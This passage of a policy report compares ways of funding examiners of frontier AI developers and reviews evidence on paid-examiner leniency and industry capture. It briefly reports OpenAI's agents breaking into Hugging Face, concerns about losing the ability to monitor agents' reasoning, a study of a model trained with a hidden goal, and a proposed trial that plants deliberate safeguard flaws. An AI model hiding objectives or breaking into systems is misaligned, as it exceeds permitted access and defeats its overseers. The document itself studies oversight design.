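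The duty to pay comes from amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). They must renew the statement at least every two years.

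This is still registration rather than licensing, because the office cannot refuse a developer that files correctly and pays. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened the portal where developers must register by 1 January.

The Act requires the department to charge developers "pro rata shares" of the office's direct and indirect costs. It does not set an amount or specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

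How the cost is split could matter a lot to smaller registrants. In the example, four of the five firms are above the revenue threshold. If those four split $300 million equally, the firm with $1 billion in revenue would owe $75 million, but if they split it by revenue, it would owe $2.7 million. New York's actual bills should be far smaller, since the office has only just started hiring. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time appointment in September.

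The penalties for not registering are weak. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The office can also demand an amount equal to any unpaid assessment.

The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. New York is therefore combining an industry levy with other money for the testing.

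### Client-pays

Under the client-pays model, the developer pays its examiner a price the two agree, and no public body has to collect a fee. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

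Under client-pays, the burden on small firms is fairly light because each developer pays only for its own examination. If examining one model costs $3 million, the smallest firm in the example pays 3% of its revenue. But the fees go to the examiners, so the government needs another source of money to supervise them.

As with licensed verifiers, the main problem is that an examiner can lose clients by being strict. Suppose all five developers use the same examiner and pay it $300 million between them, split in proportion to their revenue. The largest would provide 54% of the examiner's income, the same share as under the turnover levy. But a developer that dislikes a report can switch examiners, while it would still have to pay a levy.

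Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, would address this. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose and pay the examiners. Financially, this is a levy, so it would need a formula for each developer's share and a way to make reluctant developers contribute.

### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for examinations that neither the government nor the developer will fund. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It did not accept payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. CNBC reports that METR and other nonprofits also plan to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic.

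An examiner that takes no money from the developer, such as one funded by donations, has no fee to lose by criticising it. But the developer may still control what the examiner is allowed to see. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information.

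Donations are also too small and uncertain to support a regulator. Even if METR received all $71 million in one year, that would cover less than a quarter of the $300 million budget. Donors can move on to another cause, and a donor who owns shares in an AI company could have a conflict of interest. Donations are better suited to funding new tests and checks on the official examiners' work than to paying for compulsory annual reviews.

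### The models compared

The percentages and dollar amounts below come from the $300 million example.

| Source of money | Stability | Burden on entrants | Dependence on one payer | Reward for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Depends on Congress each year | None | Total, but the payer is Congress | None |
| Flat licence fee | Good until firms start to leave | Very high: 60% of the smallest firm's revenue | Low: 20% from each firm | None for a model; $60m a year for keeping a company licensed |
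| Hourly charges plus annual fees | Good, because annual fees fill the gap | 46% plus reviews if annual fees are equal; about 4% with one review if they follow revenue | Low if annual fees are equal, high if they follow revenue | Almost none |
| Application fees alone | Poor | High: 15% for each application | Depends on who applies most | $15m if due on approval; none directly if due on submission |
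| Application fees plus annual product fees | Good if the regulator resets the fees each year | Fairly high: 3% to apply, then 6% a year per model | Depends on who has the most models | $6m a year per model, or almost none if fees reset |
| User levy with the DSA's profit cap | Poor for AI: $11.1m at most if profits are 20% of revenue | Very low, and nothing for a firm with no profit | Depends on users and profits | None for a model |
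| Turnover levy | Good, if the regulator can adjust the rate | Low: 0.27% | High: 54% from the largest firm | None for a model; up to $162m a year for keeping a company licensed |
| Client-pays | Depends on keeping clients | Moderate: about 3% for one examination | High, and the payer can leave | High, if clients prefer lenient examiners |
| Philanthropy | Poor | None | Often high, with a few large donors | None from the developer |

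## Evidence on whether paying the examiner changes the verdict

Client-pays does badly in the comparison of fee models because a strict examiner may lose its client. Researchers have looked for this effect in pollution audits, bond ratings and bank supervision. They have also studied whether the deadlines that came with drug companies' fees affected the safety of new medicines. There is no comparable study of AI verifiers, mainly because there are so few verifiers.

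### When does strictness pay?

Suppose an examiner finds a problem that its client would like it to overlook. An examiner that cares only about money will still report the problem if:

d × P > q × V

Here d is the chance that somebody detects the leniency, P is the penalty for it, q is the chance that strictness loses the client, and V is what the client is worth. If the client is worth $10 million and strictness has a 50% chance of losing it, being strict costs the examiner $5 million on average. With a penalty of $20 million, the chance of detection must exceed 25% for leniency to cost more.

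This condition is a simplification and doesn't come from the studies below. It ignores honesty, which keeps many examiners strict even when leniency would earn them more, but it helps show what a reform changes. If a regulator chooses the examiner and pays it from a common fund, q falls close to zero, and even a small chance of detection is enough to deter leniency. A heavier fine raises P, but has no effect if nobody checks the examiner's work.

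Suppose the regulator rechecks one verdict in five. If a recheck always exposes leniency, d is 20% and the penalty must exceed $25 million. If it exposes leniency only half the time, the penalty must exceed $50 million.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

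The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. In the condition, P was therefore large and d was close to zero.

Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although doing one properly cost around $800 for a typical textile factory. This gap suggests that some auditors were skipping some measurements.

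The trial covered 473 factories in two regions over two years. About half kept the old system, and the other half got a package of four changes:

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose the auditor | An auditor might skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat fee of about $900 | A factory that chose its auditor could still shop for a lenient one |
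| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | A reputation for leniency would still attract clients |
| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | Auditors earned about $700 to $1,050, depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks | It needs back-checks to measure accuracy |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. Back-checks at the same factories found that 59% did. The false readings tended to be just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The package cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%.

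Of the 34 audit firms in the second year, 15 worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution in the factories to which the researchers had assigned them than in those that had hired them directly. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The arrangement affected whether auditors who knew how to do the job actually did it.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories discharged cleaner water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It ordered a closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times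 the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

#### Which change did the work?

The trial can't fully isolate the effect of central payment, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package of changes. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks also started together, so comparing results over time can't separate their effects either.

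Bonuses for accuracy started a year later. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed factories had been falling as the factories cleaned up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers didn't randomise when the bonuses started, though, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain part of the jump.

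The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors then reported more accurately at these factories if a client of theirs had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that somebody might be watching.

So the trial is strong evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show that central payment would have worked on its own. An AI law that paid verifiers from a levy but let each developer choose its verifier would leave out the trial's assignment of auditors, and if it didn't require retests, it would leave out the back-checks too. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers started colluding with auditors.

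### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but now the issuer (the company or government selling the bond) usually pays.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a gap in timing to study rating agencies' switch to charging bond issuers. It reports that Standard & Poor's (S&P) started charging issuers in 1974, four years after its competitor Moody's. During those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models.

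S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P started charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer or the issuer had more need of a lenient rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too, so payment is the more convincing explanation. The evidence doesn't show that S&P's earlier ratings were more accurate, since an agency that depends on investors might be too cautious.

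Two other studies address that problem. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had used an agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, which suggests they didn't entirely believe the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compares an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one rating the same companies. The gap between their ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the condition would predict if V matters.

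Leniency also seems to bring in business. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* examines a recalibration of Moody's and Fitch's rating scales that gave their clients better ratings. Both agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share. This shows that issuers reward an agency whose ratings are higher. It isn't evidence that the agencies favoured particular clients, because the change affected whole categories of bonds.

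The consequences were most serious in the 2008 financial crisis. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that got the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded. The way agencies were paid was only part of the problem. Their models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so an investor-paid agency using the same models would have made many of the same mistakes.

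#### The defence of issuer-pays

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done that while rating nearly all of them too highly. A teacher who adds 20 marks to every exam also keeps the students in the right order. Correct ranking is not enough for AI licensing because a licence usually has a pass mark, so a verifier that can rank five models by danger but passes all of them would be little use.

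Letting investors pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors face rules that make it expensive to hold bonds with low ratings, so they benefit when a high-yield bond gets a better rating. The paper is a draft about one agency, but it suggests that an examiner's independence depends on whether the payer has a stake in the verdict, even when the payer isn't the firm being examined.

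In 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law required only a study of the idea. When Duflo and colleagues published their trial in 2013, the examined firm hired its own auditor in every audit market they knew of.

### Do bank supervisors go easy on the banks that fund them?

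In the United States, a state agency and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set by law. Because both agencies use the same rating scale and examine the same banks, researchers can compare their ratings without worrying that the stricter agency got the worse banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to study examinations from 1996 to 2010. The published version (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets when federal supervisors were in charge, so tougher examiners seem to have changed what banks admitted as well as their ratings. Slides for *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) similarly show that banks are more likely to revise their financial statements after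 an on-site examination, especially a federal one.

The federal supervisors were tougher, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 version, however, bank failures were more common in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones. This makes it less likely that the federal supervisors were simply too harsh.

The rotation between state and federal examiners doesn't isolate the effect of fees, because the two also differ in their staff, budgets and political oversight. State agencies are generally funded by fees from the banks they charter, and a bank can switch to a federal charter if it dislikes its treatment. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which do the federal examinations of state banks, don't charge these banks for them.

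The researchers also changed their explanation. In 2012 they thought that regulatory capture by the industry and the characteristics of the supervisors' staff explained some of the difference. They later attributed the difference to the local economy and, to some extent, to supervisors' resources, and found no support for corruption as a cause. State supervisors may have been lenient with weak banks because closing them would hurt local borrowers, regardless of who paid for the examination. The study is therefore good evidence that an examiner's institution affects its verdict, but only weak evidence that its funding does.

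State regulators disputed the findings, objecting to some of the data and to two of the four authors working in the Federal Reserve system, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012), also sent the authors written comments. The conflict of interest is real, but the researchers couldn't choose which banks each supervisor examined, which limits how much they could have biased the comparison.

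#### Fees that rise with the size of the bank

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014), a working paper, finds that higher fees are associated with more lenient bank regulation. Some federal bank regulators charge fees that rise with a bank's size, at a rate that changes at certain sizes. The paper compares banks around those sizes, where the fee changes more abruptly than anything else about the bank. Its theory predicts more lenient regulation in return for higher fees when the regulator's budget is tight.

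This study comes closer to testing the effect of payment than the rotation study does, because the same regulator examines all the banks in the comparison. However, leniency is hard to observe directly, and banks near a change in the fee rate may not be typical. The finding is still a warning for AI regulators funded by a levy. A public agency can't lose a developer to a competitor as a private verifier can, but it may be reluctant to upset a firm that supplies half its income.

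The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a former federal regulator of savings banks, depended on fees from lenders that could choose a different regulator. A Senate investigation in 2011 found that Washington Mutual had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency didn't make it fix them, and the bank failed in 2008. Lenders could also switch to the OTS from another regulator, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. The agency responded weakly to problems its examiners had found, although one case can't show that fees were the cause.

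### Drug-review deadlines

A drug company's application fee doesn't depend on the FDA's decision, so the concern here is the review deadlines that came with the fees.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

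| Problem after approval | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have serious problems of this kind. The result for withdrawals is compatible with a small increase or a very large one.

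FDA staff disputed the analysis in the same journal. They argued that the data contained errors and that the corrected data did not support a link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter's team stood by its conclusion. The dispute over the data matters because the numbers are so small that reclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially.

Better data wouldn't solve another problem, which is that reviewers can approve an easy case early, while a difficult one may take them up to the deadline. Drugs with hidden dangers could therefore be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed.

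In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (2014), by Cassie Frank and colleagues, compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law that introduced the fees. It found that 26.7% of the later drugs received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of the earlier ones. But medicines and safety monitoring also changed over those years, so the fees and deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

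Even if faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs, patients could still be better off. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access under the 1992 law was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years. But for an AI model that could help cause a pandemic, one bad approval could outweigh the benefits of many fast ones.

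These studies suggest that the industry can influence a review by bargaining over how long it takes, even when no payment depends on the result. A 30-day limit on AI reviews, such as the one Hassabis proposed, carries the same risk. None of the studies shows that the FDA approved drugs to earn fees.

### What the breast-implant scandal does and doesn't show

Opponents of letting manufacturers pay certifiers often cite the industrial-silicone fraud at the implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had hired as its notified body, announced all eight of its visits between November 1998 and November 2008 in advance. It didn't inspect the implants or PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone.

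When PIP wanted to keep selling saline-filled implants in the United States, the FDA inspected its factory in 2000, found serious problems with quality control and sent a warning letter. PIP hadn't chosen or hired the FDA's inspector, so the contrast with TÜV is consistent with the worry that examiners are more lenient when the client pays them. But the FDA was looking at a different type of implant and didn't discover the industrial silicone either. French inspectors found it only in 2010, after surgeons had noticed unusually frequent ruptures in the implants, which hundreds of thousands of women had by then received.

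The condition at the start of this section applies to an examiner who has found a problem and must decide whether to report it. There is no good evidence that TÜV ever knew about the silicone. Payment may matter earlier, when an examiner decides how hard to look, because a client is unlikely to want an extra week of searching. But European rules at the time didn't require TÜV to look much harder. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV's responsibility, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

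So PIP is better evidence for surprise inspections and access to records than for any particular fee model. A publicly funded certifier that announced its visits and did not check the records could also have missed the fraud.

### Where the results agree and where they clash

| Setting | What the comparison changes | Did the verdict change? | How well it isolates payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors | Assignment, payment and checking together | Yes, by a lot | Poorly, though the trial was random |
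| S&P's bond ratings | Who pays | Yes, where the agency had most at stake | Fairly well |
| Egan-Jones's bond ratings | How much yield a bond offers investors | Yes, in favour of higher yields | Poorly, since it covers one investor-paid agency |
| State and federal bank supervisors | The whole institution | Yes | Poorly |
| Fee-funded bank regulators | The size of the fee | Yes, in a working paper | Fairly well |
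| FDA reviews | Closeness to a deadline | Disputed | Not at all, since the fee doesn't depend on the verdict |
| PIP's certifier | Nothing | Unknown | Not at all |

The studies agree most closely where the payer cares about the verdict and can take its business elsewhere. Gujarat's factories and S&P's issuers could both switch examiners, and in both cases the examiners favoured the payer. The findings on longer client relationships and on market-share gains from higher ratings also fit this pattern.

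The evidence from Gujarat and Egan-Jones differs on whether changing the payer would solve the problem. Gujarat's common fund had no stake in any single reading, and it paid enough to cover the work. Investors who pay for ratings do have a stake in them, and Egan-Jones seems to have rated in their favour. A central fund for AI verifiers would therefore need some protection from whoever controls it. If the largest developers controlled the fund, it might be little better than letting them hire the verifiers themselves.

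The bank studies also disagree about why regulators are lenient. The fee-schedule paper suggests that regulators respond to their budgets, while the later work on rotation found other reasons. Both could be right, since an agency can worry about its budget and the local economy at the same time. If so, removing the payment would remove only part of the leniency.

### Why AI verifiers might behave differently

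Examiners of AI developers have very few potential clients, so losing one would hurt them much more than it would hurt a Gujarat audit firm with dozens of small clients. In the earlier example, the largest developer supplied $162 million of the examiner's $300 million income. If strictness had a 50% chance of losing that developer, its expected cost to the examiner would be $81 million, counting only one year's income. If leniency had a 25% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $324 million to deter it, which is more than the examiner earns in a year.

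There may also be very few verifiers. This could lower q, because a developer that dislikes its verifier's report has fewer places to go. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputation, but add that even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight. Three agencies dominate credit ratings, for example. Having few verifiers also makes the government less willing to revoke a licence, so a verifier may expect a much smaller penalty than the rules set out.

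The biggest difference between auditing pollution in Gujarat and testing AI systems is measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same type of instrument in the same chimney a few days later. If the auditor had reported 140 and the second team found 300, somebody had probably lied. Two honest AI testers, however, can reach different conclusions because one tried a better prompt or spent longer on the test. A regulator that punished every disagreement would therefore punish honest testers too, but a regulator that excused every disagreement would never catch a lenient tester.

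AI verifiers would also need time to learn how each developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated settings, but Mählmann's results suggest that long relationships can lead to better ratings than a client deserves. One compromise would be a fixed term of perhaps three years that neither side can end early or renew. The verifier could then learn the developer's systems without having to please the developer to keep the contract.

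### A trial for AI verifiers

Anyone running a trial would first have to solve the measurement problem. The most direct way is to give verifiers some models with known flaws. For example, the regulator could ask a developer to prepare a copy of its model whose safeguards fail when someone asks about pathogens in a particular way. The verifier would examine the copy without knowing that the flaw was deliberate.

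Researchers have already tried a small version of this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four groups to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The experiment tested whether the groups could find the flaw, but a trial of verifiers would also test whether they reported it when they risked losing a client.

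The regulator could run two lotteries for each examination:

1. The first decides whether the developer chooses and pays the verifier, or the regulator assigns one and pays it from a common fund.
2. The second decides whether the verifier's work is open to a back-check, with a penalty for careless or misleading reports. The verifier would know the result before it started.

The fee should be the same in every group. In Gujarat, the reformed system paid auditors almost twice the usual price, which makes it harder to tell whether assignment or higher pay improved their work. Developers in the client-pays group must also be free to drop a verifier afterwards, or the trial would remove the pressure it is meant to measure. Each verifier should work under all four combinations, so that a difference between the groups doesn't just reflect which verifiers were in them.

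The main result would be the share of planted flaws that verifiers reported. The regulator should also record how many hours the verifiers spent and how often a developer dropped a verifier after a critical report. The drop rate would be a direct estimate of q, which is currently a guess.

If verifiers chosen by developers missed 30% of planted flaws and assigned verifiers missed 10%, an ordinary trial would need about 60 planted flaws in each group, or 120 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If five developers each released 20 updates a year, and each update was examined separately for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, there would be 600 examinations in two years. The regulator would have to plant a flaw in one out of every five.

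The same 120 flaws could also test the effect of back-checks, since half of each group would face them. Testing whether the two reforms work only in combination would take about four times as many flaws. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice, because examinations by the same verifier tend to go wrong in the same way, and there might be only three or four verifiers.

If assignment made most of the difference, Congress would have good reason to keep the provision in Trahan's outline of revisions to the FRONTIER Act that has the government assign evaluators. If back-checks worked just as well without assignment, developers could go on choosing their verifiers, and the regulator could spend its money on retests. If every group missed the same large share of flaws, the problem would be the tests, and changing who paid for them would make little difference.

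## How capture happens in AI policy, and which safeguards limit it

Assigning verifiers and retesting models would make it harder for a developer to get a lenient examination. The developer could still try to influence the law that sets the pass mark, the people who design the tests, or the official who reads the report.

### Why a regulator might give in

Stigler's account of capture starts with who has enough at stake to act. If a weaker licence condition saved five developers $50 million a year each and cost the public $250 million a year, each American household would lose about $2 a year. Hardly anybody would write to Congress over $2, but a developer could spend $8 million a year on lobbying and still be $42 million better off.

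In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model the relationship between Congress, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes finds evidence about the firm that Congress can't see, and it can either report the evidence or claim to have found nothing. If the firm gains from the agency's silence, it can offer the agency a share of that gain, perhaps as a future job instead of cash. The firm therefore has reason to buy an official's silence only if the official has some discretion and knows something that nobody else does.

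An AI examiner could easily be in that position. If a three-month delay would cost a developer $300 million in sales, avoiding it by offering the examiner a job paying an extra $700,000 a year would be a bargain. In the model, Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for the evidence it reports, giving it less discretion, or reducing what the firm stands to gain. Congress could also have the examiner's raw results go to a second office at the same time, so that the examiner couldn't hide them.

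### Interviews with policy experts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of how AI companies influence American policy. Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews with experts, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts from the EU or the UK. The researchers did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

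Wei asked the experts about the goals of regulation and what the companies wanted. He then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most and whether any were missing. Two of the researchers wrote a list of codes (labels for goals, actors and channels), and the other two applied it to the transcripts independently. The first two settled any disagreements. The paper reports that the coders rarely disagreed but gives no agreement statistic.

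| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research that suits the industry | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or choosing what to release | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
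| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none at all, which is almost the opposite of Wheeler's worry about a "golden ticket". Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of those thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. Most of the experts also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy.

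The numbers measure how often the experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. The experts may have taken some of their ideas from Wei's table, and the sample was small and not random. They were also describing a country with no AI licence. A company that fights a licence before Congress creates it might later want to keep it hard to get, but we can't tell from interviews in early 2024 whether that would happen.

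### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap between the totals to the companies' different accounting methods.

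Axios reported in April that the AI labs still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies (*Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Fortune counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI.

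The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the whole digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying spending doesn't show that a decision changed, and that disclosures list topics but don't always reveal which side the company took. For example, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help them warn each other about dangerous models or keep others out of the market.

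Money from the AI industry also supported both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

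NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

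Anthropic's support for strict rules could reflect self-interest, as Stigler's theory suggests, or sincere belief in its own warnings, and the company would spend its money the same way in either case. A better test is whether the laws it supports cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and whether the public gets enough safety in return.

### Control of information and access

Officials who know less than the companies often have to ask them for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant firms supplying this expertise have their own interests. Companies can also withhold information. One of Wei's experts noted that OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

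There is less evidence that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules about AI. It found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

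Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture a regulator. Their study counts citations, though, so it can't detect test results a company never disclosed or arguments it made in private meetings. It also doesn't measure whether agencies followed the comments. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

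#### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack. Korbak was the nonprofits' main technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

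Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried NPR's report. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies dismissing them for raising concerns and says it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment to NPR.

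thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private, so those outsiders couldn't check its account.

The dispute involved no government decision, so it isn't evidence of capture, but it does matter for licence design. An evaluator needs help from employees who know where to look, and the company can dismiss those employees. The three researchers said their dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid to speak.

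*Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for industry whistleblowers. A licence could go further and require the developer to name staff who may speak freely to the examiner. The developer would have to give the regulator written reasons before dismissing any of them. It could still punish a real leak, but the regulator could check that the leak had happened.

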